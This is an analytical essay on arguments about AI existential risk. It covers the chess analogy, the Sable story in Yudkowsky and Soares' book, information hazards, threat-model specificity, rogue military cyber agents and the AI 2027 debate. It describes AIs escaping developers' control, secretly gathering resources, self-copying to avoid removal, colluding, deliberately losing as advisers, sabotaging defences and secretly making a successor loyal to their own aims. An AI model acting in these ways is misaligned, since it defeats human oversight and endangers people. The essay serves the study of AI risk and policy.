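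titotal was right that superior skill doesn't guarantee victory, but the experiment made the necessary head start look smaller than it is against an opponent that exploits human weaknesses. Neither result can be converted into armies or data centres, and titotal doesn't claim that it can. Several readers thought chess understates the value of intelligence, because a better player gains more in larger and more open games, and real life may be the largest of all. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. But size isn't the only thing that matters. The weather is an enormous system, and the best forecaster alive can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

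People's head start over AI in the real world might also shrink. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources. People could then lose without facing a superintelligence.

### Capability and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change its surroundings. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kalish explains their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. Those people assume that a more capable model will almost inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this. They think institutions, incentives and regulation can determine how much power a capable system gets.

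Some historical evidence suggests that greater intelligence doesn't always bring power. Understanding AI points out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped to win the Second World War without gaining much political power. Only governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages on the necessary scale, so Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge of people who were arguably more intelligent than they were. But those scientists mostly wanted the same thing as their leaders, so the example is weak evidence about an AI system whose goals differ from those of the people in charge.

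The review also observes that a person can avoid losing to a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. It argues that the question should therefore be whether the best AI will be much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI, instead of whether AI will be much smarter than people. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer the advisers either, and that the AI systems might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Unlike a copy of Stockfish, a misaligned adviser might have a reason to lose on purpose. Kraus answers that alignment would not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

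A simpler reply is that people may hand over power voluntarily. Astral Codex Ten argues that the book doesn't need its elaborate account of an AI hacking its way to influence, because investors would compete to build automated factories for it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI would spread slowly. The distinction between capability and power still holds, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Safety then depends on what people allow AI systems to run, and anyone who wants to limit that has to consider which kinds of access would be dangerous.

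### One story, not a prediction

The middle part of the book tells how an AI system called Sable escapes its developers' control, secretly gathers resources, causes a pandemic, and gains more computing power as people turn to it for help. Humanity eventually dies out. It may seem odd that authors who consider the route unpredictable describe one in such detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that their scenario "isn't a prediction". They chose it because it was "plausible and easy to write", as they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, and set it in the near future so that they would have less to invent. They would have preferred to tell ten stories, or a hundred, and they sketch other ways one could begin. In one, progress stalls for years until someone discovers a better algorithm. In another, AI improves gradually and people patch each problem as it appears,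 until on an ordinary day the systems are able to push humanity aside. They base their case on the arguments earlier in the book, and invite doubters to write an equally detailed story that ends well. They expect such stories to make AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

This position is consistent, since showing that Sable's plan would fail removes only one path out of many. But a single chosen story can't show that nearly all paths end the same way, and readers can easily mistake the story for the argument, as Quirk feared they would. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the whole book for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence.

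Some details of the story also matter more than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows. Sable becomes dangerous suddenly because a fictional technique makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the book considers such a jump likely, it should defend that view, because the jump is a main point of disagreement with people who expect gradual progress and many competing systems. Gradual progress would give developers more time to notice the danger and respond.

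Kraus similarly complains that the rest of the world hardly reacts to Sable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI rules. In reality, European and Californian rules for large models were in force by late 2026, and AI companies had disclosed break-ins by their own models. These responses may not be enough, but whether people respond in time affects the size of their head start, and one of the chess comparison's premises concerns that head start.

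### What the argument supports

The argument can justify concern even if extinction isn't an easy prediction. Quirk doubts that a superintelligence would certainly turn on people, but thinks nobody should build one whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. The book also has a fallback for unconvinced readers, who can hopefully see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". This claim is much weaker than the title's and much easier to defend.

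If the argument succeeds, it also supports measures to stop the contest from starting. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against further AI progress, with inspections of large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres that break the rules. The case for these measures depends on a view of how someone would build a superintelligence, but not on a forecast of how it would act. Inspections work only if developers need large collections of chips, so they would also ban research into training powerful AI with fewer chips.

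The argument gives much less help in choosing among smaller measures. In its strongest form, it implies that a superintelligence would find a way around any of them, so r in the decision rule is close to zero for each one and the rule can't rank them. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the view of Yudkowsky and Soares' institute by comparing such measures to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Kraus draws the opposite lesson from Sable's story, that each obstacle Sable overcomes is a place where people could make its task harder, for example with better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or with cheap models that monitor the more capable ones. These measures are worth adopting only if the first dangerous systems are weak enough for obstacles to matter, and the comparison with Stockfish doesn't show whether they will be.

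In chess at odds, where the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, the usual point values are a poor guide to which loss matters most. Two bishops are worth six points and a rook five, yet titotal won about half the games in which Stockfish started without its bishops and only about 2% of those in which it started without a rook. The missing rook mattered less because a rook stands in the corner and does little until late in the game. Leela Chess Zero likewise concludes from Leela's results that the usual values apply to endgames, and that losing a rook at the start is closer to losing one knight than to losing two. A government that can afford to secure either AI companies or biology laboratories has a similar problem, because it can't work out which loss would hurt an opponent more just from knowing that the opponent would be stronger.

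## Why some researchers withhold or avoid detailed pathways

Researchers withhold or avoid detailed pathways for different reasons, which justify leaving out different amounts of detail. Yudkowsky and Soares do not base their case on a particular route to extinction, because they think nobody can predict one. Other researchers say less about the route than they could, some because they fear a detailed pathway would help someone follow it and others because they doubt that writing one is worth the effort. Coxon said he found specific scenarios hard to convey, not that they were too dangerous to publish.

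The scientist Michael Nielsen believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, but he finds the current arguments on both sides weak. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he attributes part of the weakness to three "persuasion paradoxes", which he thinks would be obstacles whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney".

### Pathways that people could follow

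The most direct way to show that AI could kill everyone is to describe, step by step, how it would happen. But if people could carry out the steps, publishing them would create that risk. Nielsen's example is a cheap antimatter bomb. Working instructions for one would be a much better argument than speculation that an AI system might someday find them. Even showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people assumed would strengthen the argument and make the world less safe. An AI investor complained to Nielsen that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration but called the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

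The lack of a published recipe is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an easy recipe for catastrophe exists, and an 80% chance that someone would have found it by now if it did. If anyone who found it would publish it, seeing nothing in print should lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If finders usually keep quiet, so that a real recipe would have had only a 10% chance of being published, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. Because the estimate falls in both cases, silence is never evidence that a recipe exists, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it is.

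The argument is also limited mainly to misuse, because it concerns plans that a person could use. An account of how companies might gradually hand control to systems they don't understand is no more a plan someone could follow than a history of the 2008 financial crisis is. A superintelligence that could take over the world wouldn't need people to write its plan. But a weaker system might benefit from a published plan, because companies train models on public text, so there is some reason to be careful about publishing detailed methods for evading monitoring.

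### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A convincing warning changes what people do, so it may prevent the event it predicts. Nielsen imagines a convincing argument, published around 1940, that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would then have been much less likely to build them. His real-world example is climate change, where fear of warming has helped drive investment in renewable energy.

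The absence of a predicted harm doesn't by itself discredit or vindicate the warning. Someone has to check whether people acted on the warning and whether their actions blocked the pathway. The ozone warning passes this test. Chemists identified the gases responsible, governments restricted them under the Montreal Protocol, and scientists could then measure how much of the gases remained in the air. The overpopulation warnings of the 1970s are harder to assess. Nielsen credits urbanization, birth control and better food production with defusing the problem, but people moved to cities for reasons that had little to do with the warnings.

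Both checks require a pathway, so this paradox is no reason to withhold one. If a convincing account tends to avert the harm, that is a reason to publish it. Detail can also show that a fear is unfounded. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. They could calculate this because the fear concerned particular nuclear reactions.

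### Pathways that nobody could invent

Nielsen's remaining paradox is that no pathway people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters cleverer than themselves, which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called "an opaque wall across the future". If Nielsen is right, every published story understates what a superintelligence could do, and a flaw in the story's plan is little evidence about the plans a superintelligence might actually use. The chess argument rests on a similar idea.

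But describing a step is often much easier than carrying it out. An author can write that an AI system finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software without being able to find the flaw. A scenario can therefore include steps beyond human ability, provided there is some reason to think they are possible. Nielsen accepts that even a superintelligence would have limits, such as the laws of physics. RAND's study of extinction used such limits to list what any AI system would need to kill everyone, including control over key physical systems. A government can use the list to decide what to protect, although the list is not a plan for causing extinction.

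If a pathway that people can describe needs no superhuman intelligence, people may be able to follow it with weaker AI tools, or with none. Governments then have a reason to block it, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

### Information hazards

The only reason to deliberately keep a pathway secret is the danger of helping someone follow it. This danger is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) lists many ways true information can do harm.

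A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable person needs. After a fission bomb was shown to work in 1945, physicists in other countries knew that the effort could succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something that is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many options and must search for the best, so experts who openly concentrate on one weakness shorten the search. The fact that information is already on the internet therefore doesn't fully justify publishing it.

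Attention hazards are awkward for anyone who writes threat models, because a threat model is meant to identify the weaknesses that matter. Bostrom observes that the better defenders do this, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Even so, he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

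Bostrom's list also includes the *signaling hazard*, which doesn't involve attackers. Some topics attract cranks, and serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking like cranks themselves. When a researcher avoids writing about extinction to protect their reputation, the public loses work that they might have done well.

### Ted Taylor and the simple bomb

By the mid-1960s, the physicist Ted Taylor believed that a small group could steal nuclear material and make a bomb with the help of public information, according to the obituary *Theodore Taylor, a Designer of A-Bombs Who Turned Against Them, Dies*. He refused to explain this claim, though few people were better placed to make it. At Los Alamos he had designed both the smallest and the largest fission bombs ever built, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. *Theodore B. Taylor* reports that he spent a year pressing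 for strict safeguards inside the US government and went public when officials ignored him.

The writer John McPhee brought Taylor's warning to a wide audience in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). Taylor told McPhee that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". He withheld that design, but the book laid out his threat model, which covered who might build a bomb, what they would have to steal and how poorly its owners guarded it.

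*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that even the hint prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, read McPhee's book and set out to show that an average physics student could design a bomb from public sources. He handed in his paper in 1976, and his adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave it an A and removed it from circulation. Dyson thought the design too sketchy for anyone to say whether it would explode, but he was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information.

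According to Lange in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips and Dyson then publicized the conclusion without the paper because they wanted people to know that no secrets were left. When someone at the Pakistani embassy asked for a copy, Phillips refused and went to the FBI. Many newspapers missed his point and reported that a student had got hold of nuclear secrets.

It is hard to say how much Taylor's public warning changed policy. The US Atomic Energy Commission issued stricter rules against theft on November 6, 1973 (Page, 1974, *AEC Experience in Applying Strengthened Physical Protection Requirements*), before McPhee's book came out. Taylor's earlier lobbying may have helped, but the commission also had evidence of its own failures. Auditors from GAO, the US government's audit office, described a plant where guards always patrolled at the same times, the fence had holes large enough for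 a person, and nuclear material sat in a steel building that was easy to break into. The commission agreed that such protection was inadequate and said it was correcting the problems.

Officials could decide to improve security around nuclear material without seeing a bomb design. They did need some reason to believe that a thief could turn stolen material into a weapon, and they had obtained one privately. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb using unclassified sources. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the result credible. Taylor's silence about his own design therefore did little to hinder prevention, because governments could best stop a homemade bomb by guarding the material.

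No terrorist has set off a nuclear explosion in the half-century since McPhee's book. Linda Hall Library suspects the reason is luck rather than better security. If the reason is better security, Taylor's warning may have helped prevent the attack that would have confirmed it.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to describe a threat in much more detail in the journal *Science*. Mirror bacteria would be artificial organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the normal ones. Nobody has made them, but some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they could spread unchecked, driving many species to extinction. Several of the 38 had been working toward mirror life, and Nielsen notes that they publicly abandoned the work. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The group recommended that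 nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Publishing made sense partly because the warning had to reach curious scientists, who were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria and had no wish to cause a catastrophe. The group could not have privately briefed every laboratory and student who might take up the idea later. Publication also let specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields check an argument that no single scientist was likely to master.

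The group could explain why mirror bacteria would be dangerous without telling anyone how to make them. It thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would take major technical advances. Stopping also meant giving up fairly little, because chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without creating a living organism.

The warning about mirror bacteria still created an attention hazard, since anyone looking for a biological weapon can now read about them. The researchers had to weigh that risk against the chance that a colleague would create the bacteria without knowing the danger. Publishing looks like the right choice while mirror bacteria are so hard to make, but it would be harder to defend if a small group could already make them.

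In this respect, superintelligence is more like mirror bacteria than Taylor's bomb. Most of the people trying to build it don't want a catastrophe, and explaining why it might escape their control needn't tell anyone how to build it. That is a good reason to publish detailed arguments about loss of control. But an equally careful warning might have less effect on AI companies than on the scientists who gave up mirror life, because those scientists lost a line of research, while the companies would be giving up their main business.

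### Why concrete stories are rare

Danger is only one reason detailed accounts are scarce. In a 2021 online Q&A, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, guessed at some more ordinary ones. He suggested that concrete stories are hard and slow to write, and that any story finished in a reasonable time will contain mistakes obvious to a reader with the right background. Publishing such a story is demoralizing, he said, especially if the author expects people to use the mistakes against the author's whole view.

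He also thought it unclear what anyone would do with the result. A good story is something of a public good because it may help many people a little, but most researchers are more excited about a specific plan of their own for reducing the risk. And many of the people most interested in the future of AI expected such sudden progress that there was less of a story to tell.

These guesses may explain why researchers choose other work, but they are weaker excuses for someone who asks a government to restrict an industry. Such a request burdens others, who can fairly expect the person making it to do some difficult writing. Mistakes can also be useful, because a biologist who finds one can help correct the story. *AI 2027* and the stories of Critch and Tsimerman show that people can write detailed accounts. But Christiano was right about the drawback of doing so, as Pinker's treatment of *AI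 2027* shows.

Christiano distinguished threat models from complete stories. A researcher can have views about whether future AI systems will have explicit goals, or how well people will understand those systems, without combining the views into a complete story. Publishing each view separately takes less time than writing the full story, and a mistake in one doesn't necessarily invalidate the others.

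A related worry is that debate gets stuck on one doubtful scenario. Nielsen thinks this has happened with AI systems that escape human control. Many people find such a takeover implausible and therefore dismiss all existential risk from AI. He considers this a mistake, because the power that superintelligence confers could be just as dangerous if humans control it. He recommends broadening the threat model without making it less specific.

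His own example, a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for a biological weapon, starts as a simple sketch. He then considers objections, such as that safeguards would block the request or that hardly anyone wants to end the world. He answers the second with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that used nerve gas in the 1990s and had more than 10,000 recruits. A reader who rejects one of his answers can see which parts of the argument depend on it. But a failed example should sometimes count against the whole view, because if the author chose the best scenario available, readers have reason to trust the others less.

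### The limits of secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for a weapon recipe, which could give an attacker a missing step but contains little that the public needs. Details of a software flaw are different, because they help an attacker only until someone fixes the flaw. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but such a deadline works only if someone is able to fix the problem.

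For most institutional failures, the benefits of publishing a detailed pathway outweigh the risks. Regulators could use an account of how commercial pressure might lead an AI company to shorten its safety tests or let a model check its own work, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it. The same goes for Critch and Tsimerman's story in which machines gradually outbid people for land, since nobody in the story is following a plan. Anyone who cites information hazards as a reason to withhold such pathways should be able to say who would misuse the information, and how.

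Secrecy can also protect a weak argument. Someone with a real recipe and someone with only a hunch can both say that the details are too dangerous to share. If 90% of people with a recipe would say this and 30% of people without one would, the statement triples the odds that the speaker has a recipe, but it provides no evidence if both groups are equally likely to say it. Taylor's record as a designer made him more credible than a stranger would have been, but he came to distrust the nuclear industry partly because of its excessive secrecy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor's Interview*.

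Organizations have further motives for keeping secrets. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets gives insiders status and power. AI companies that redact threat scenarios may be protecting the public, but they may also be avoiding embarrassment or keeping information from competitors.

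Withholding a pathway may only delay its spread. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* recounts how the secret of the hydrogen bomb, once an icon of nuclear secrecy, later appeared in children's textbooks. The delay is valuable if someone uses it to build a defence.

### Partial and private disclosure

An author who has a dangerous pathway can share every detail with the people able to block it without revealing it to potential attackers. But officials can ignore a private briefing, as they did Taylor's, and the public can't tell whether it contained anything convincing. One solution would be to include sceptics and let them publish their verdict. If several people who had doubted the danger reported that the pathway had changed their minds, outsiders would have some evidence that it was convincing without seeing the steps. Dyson played a similar role for Phillips when he vouched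 for how much a student could find out.

Another option is to publish the structure of a threat model and leave out the key steps. Nielsen does this with what he calls "recipes for ruin". He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world by following a simple recipe. He gives no recipe, but lists four things that might keep people safe: no such recipe exists, superintelligent AI can't find one, safeguards stop people from obtaining it, or nobody who obtains it is willing and able to use it. Readers can dispute each of these without learning anything dangerous. Someone who gives each protection a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of about 6%.

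Withholding details lets sceptics say that the argument fails at the missing step. Nielsen can't show that a recipe for ruin exists. He offers analogies such as fire, which one person can start at no cost and which can cause billions of dollars in damage. This makes the idea less strange, but burning a city is far less destructive than ending the world. Leaving out the steps doesn't remove the idea hazard either, as Taylor's remark to McPhee showed.

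Publishing only the structure works best when the proposed measure doesn't depend on the omitted details. Governments could guard plutonium without knowing Taylor's design. But if the missing step could take two forms that require different defences, whoever chooses between those defences needs to see the full account.

Authors can also submit their work for review before publication. This helps when many people might make the same discovery. If ten researchers independently find a dangerous pathway, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Researchers can reduce it by agreeing to consult the same reviewers and follow their decision.

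Review has worked poorly when it came late. In December 2011, an American biosecurity board recommended that two journals omit the methods from papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. By then, the researchers had finished the experiments and one had presented results at a conference. In March 2012, the board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Even experts who had read everything disagreed about the danger. When reviewers do decide to withhold a pathway, they could set a date to reconsider, so that anyone who still wants it kept secret has to justify that again.

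## The case that vague warnings block useful policy

When a warning leaves out the pathway, for whatever reason, the people who are supposed to act on it have to manage without one. Critics argue that this makes useful policy impossible, because without a pathway nobody can:

1. rank one safety measure above another
2. settle the details of a measure
3. notice that a measure is failing
4. persuade the people who would have to pay for it

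Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a government might know exactly which measure it wanted and still fail to persuade the companies that would bear the cost.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint in 2023, more than three years before Coxon's critics. That April, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he responded to a paper in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection probably favours AI systems over humans. Cowen asked why Hendrycks had relied on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics have so many formal models. In May he said on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world was supposed to end (*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). He said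 that fears about AI, unlike those about COVID-19 and climate change, did not come with models that people could test against data. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) reproduces a summary of the episode, which adds that he found the worriers too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

A model of how AI could cause a catastrophe would help officials compare policies, as epidemic models do. An epidemic model calculates how many people each patient infects, so an official can use it to estimate how far closing schools would reduce infections. A warning that a disease could be very bad isn't enough to make that estimate. But epidemiologists take many of their figures from earlier outbreaks, and nobody has data from an earlier superintelligence. Researchers have modelled part of the process. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research, and compares its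 forecasts with data. This is roughly the development model in Rohin Shah's definition of a threat model, but it doesn't calculate how the resulting AI would harm anyone.

In another 2023 argument, Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that extinction was one distant possibility among many. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) accused him of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, Alexander argued, not knowing what it would do would be no reason to feel safe. He added that past cases don't settle the question, because the answer depends on which ones are counted. By his estimate, none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, but in all of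 the dozen or so cases where a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, the new species wiped out the old.

Alexander was right that the lack of a model is no reason to assume a low probability. But in his starship example, whether people should send a greeting, move into shelters or prepare missiles depends on what the aliens want, and his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction doesn't help anyone choose.

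### Ranking measures

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) find that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague" terms. Such descriptions show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but not what to do about it. One paper they cite warns that an AI system's goals could clash with human interests, but does not specify how the system would then cause large-scale damage. They argue that such accounts let readers conclude that governments can wait for clearer signs.

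Dubber and Lazar describe a more concrete threat, a military AI cyber agent that would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. States have reasons to build one, because threatening another country's electricity or water gives them leverage, and a small state without nuclear weapons could deter enemies with a system that retaliates automatically. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy such agents before testing them properly. An agent might then escape its owners' control, during an operation or from the laboratory. A runaway robot tank would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself, and copies spread across many countries could survive the loss of any one data centre. Dubber and Lazar acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence of such an agent. They thought the weakest of the required capabilities was deciding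 independently what to do once inside a network.

Dubber and Lazar use this threat model to rank measures. They want states to stop their cyber tools from leaking and to keep them away from proxy groups. They want researchers to find ways to detect and disable a rogue agent, and power and water operators to divide their networks into segments and keep manual controls. They place little hope in an international ban, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect, and because a ban might make defenders complacent.

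The detail also gives sceptics specific claims to dispute. One objection is that autonomous agents would be too brittle to operate unsupervised. Dubber and Lazar reply that networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. The worms are only partial evidence, because they followed fixed routines and didn't have to plan. Dubber and Lazar have a better answer to the objection that a large model would be detected when it copied itself, which is that organizations have repeatedly failed to notice thieves taking hundreds of gigabytes of data.

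Yet Dubber and Lazar admit that many of these recommendations "are not new". Security experts recommended segmented networks and offline backups long before concerns about AI agents, and a coarse threat model in which hostile software gets into the power grid is enough to justify both. The more detailed account mainly changes how urgent the recommendations are. If copies of an agent might be impossible to remove completely, operators could never be sure that their digital controls were clean, so manual controls become more valuable, as do tools that detect the copying early. The account also concerns a smaller harm than extinction. Dubber and Lazar's scale for catastrophes starts at the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

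The pathway to catastrophe matters most for ranking policies when a measure reduces one danger and increases another. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, observes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies could keep them from terrorists but could also help a small group dominate everyone else. Someone who fears the second outcome would want the models widely available. A warning that AI might end badly gives no reason to prefer either policy.

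### Settling the details

Even people who agree on a measure may have different things in mind. Barak lists six activities that "pausing AI" could mean stopping, including training bigger models, improving current ones, doing research on capabilities, and serving existing models to customers. The choice affects how companies would respond. Barak thinks that if they could still sell old models but not release new ones, they might compete even harder to win customers before the pause ended. Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving capabilities leaves most of these questions open.

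In October 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to expose such gaps. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. The paper lists six weaknesses that this exercise can reveal.

| Weakness | Example | What the writer has to work out |
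|---|---|---|
| An appeal to values that nobody opposes | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | How it would work in practice |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | Which jobs AGI could not also do |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | What the winner would do with its lead |
| Optimistic assumptions about incentives | An international safety agreement | Why countries would not look for a way out |
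| Inconsistency | A pause that depends on missing technology | Who builds the technology, and when |
| Missing the main problem | Making AI developers legally liable for harm | How liability changes the outcome |

The liability example is set in the world of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to make its AI research 50 times faster, but isn't sure whether the system is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give up the company's lead. Liability may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it is hard to see how the threat of a lawsuit would settle this decision, because there might be no courts left if OpenBrain lost control.

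The team accepts that someone who mainly fears misuse could reach the opposite conclusion, because most crimes leave courts able to make a company pay. A supporter of liability could also use the story to repair the proposal, for instance by requiring OpenBrain to buy insurance before it runs Agent-4, so that it pays in advance. But insurers can't cover a loss larger than their assets, so the premium would still be too low to reflect the risk of extinction.

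The method also helped its inventors find a mistake of their own. While drafting a plan for the US government, they wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI system that surpassed the best human programmers. They then realized that a robust agreement would require checking compliance, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their current priorities to match. AI Futures Project published the finished plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

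A reader commenting on the announcement soon pointed out that the plan also had a gap. It covers many possibilities but not a US government takeover of the AI companies, which the reader said politicians would have strong motives to attempt. The plan had left this out despite about a year of work. A vaguer plan would have had the same gap, but readers would have found it harder to see.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client can reasonably require without committing to accept the bid. If 90% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by only 1.5, while a failure divides them by four. The test also suits large plans better than small measures, which may help a little without changing the scenario's outcome. For a small measure, the team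 suggests looking for a scenario in which it matters and asking how far-fetched that scenario is.

The team concedes that detailed scenarios have four drawbacks. Readers may argue over minor specifics, because a story doesn't show which details its author is sure of or which ones the argument depends on. Busy officials can absorb a list of principles faster than a long narrative. Writers may grow more confident while glossing over parts they still don't understand. They may also become attached to one version of the future, especially because people tend to find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

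### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of whether detail helps, because critics have had time to use the detail it provides. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, each AI system helps to build and align the next, until Agent-4 secretly makes its successor loyal to Agent-4's aims. In one of the two endings, the fictional company OpenBrain slows down to make its AI's reasoning readable to humans. In the other, it keeps racing and almost everyone dies.

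In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, goes through the scenario's fatal ending step by step. He expects slower progress than the scenario depicts, but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay about where they were. The scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029, so he argues that people should have much better protection by 2030 than they do today.

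Against the story's biological weapons, he proposes cleaner indoor air, tests that quickly tell people they are infected, monitoring for unknown viruses, and stronger immune defences. He guesses that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid isolation by a factor of three, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 15 others. Dividing that by 18 gives less than one, so the outbreak dies out. The figure of 18 comes from multiplying the effects of separate measures, which is right only if each works as well alongside the others as it would alone. It also applies to existing diseases, whereas whoever designed a weapon could take the defences into account. Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI system that already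 held a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily.

His defences work only if the AI does not control the forces that provide physical security everywhere, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control what people believe. On hacking, he expects software developers with strong AI tools to find flaws before attackers do. To keep the AI from controlling beliefs, he suggests giving people an AI adviser that is loyal to them, starting with officials and other decision makers.

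These conditions led Buterin to unusual policy conclusions. He still favours slowing down superintelligence and making AI companies more transparent. But he thinks opposing open-weight models or helping one American company win the race becomes more dangerous, because the defences depend on nobody getting too far ahead.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) answered that in the fatal ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The same misaligned systems would have to produce the protective devices, and could quietly sabotage them. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, and agreed with Buterin about open-weight models. He also challenged Buterin to write his own scenario in a few pages, which amounts to scenario scrutiny. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal advisers in time. In the same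 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences arrive early enough. If they do, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of delusions that other AI systems have encouraged?

The exchange narrowed the disagreement to whether a capable and trustworthy AI would exist outside the dominant group. A government can influence that, for example by opposing a merger of the leading companies. It can also clean the air in schools and hospitals before that disagreement is settled, because cleaner air would reduce ordinary disease as well. The researcher Abram Demski objected, as Yudkowsky and Soares might, that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can describe. If so, blocking the methods in the story would stop only weaker systems.

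### Noticing failure

Nobody can test a safety measure against extinction itself, so officials have to watch for earlier signs of danger, and a vague warning doesn't suggest any. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers can increasingly assess loss of control by measuring what models can do and how often they do it. The signs they study include resistance to shutdown and the ability to replicate without help. These measurements weaken Dubber and Lazar's complaint, even though none of them requires a complete account of how a catastrophe would happen.

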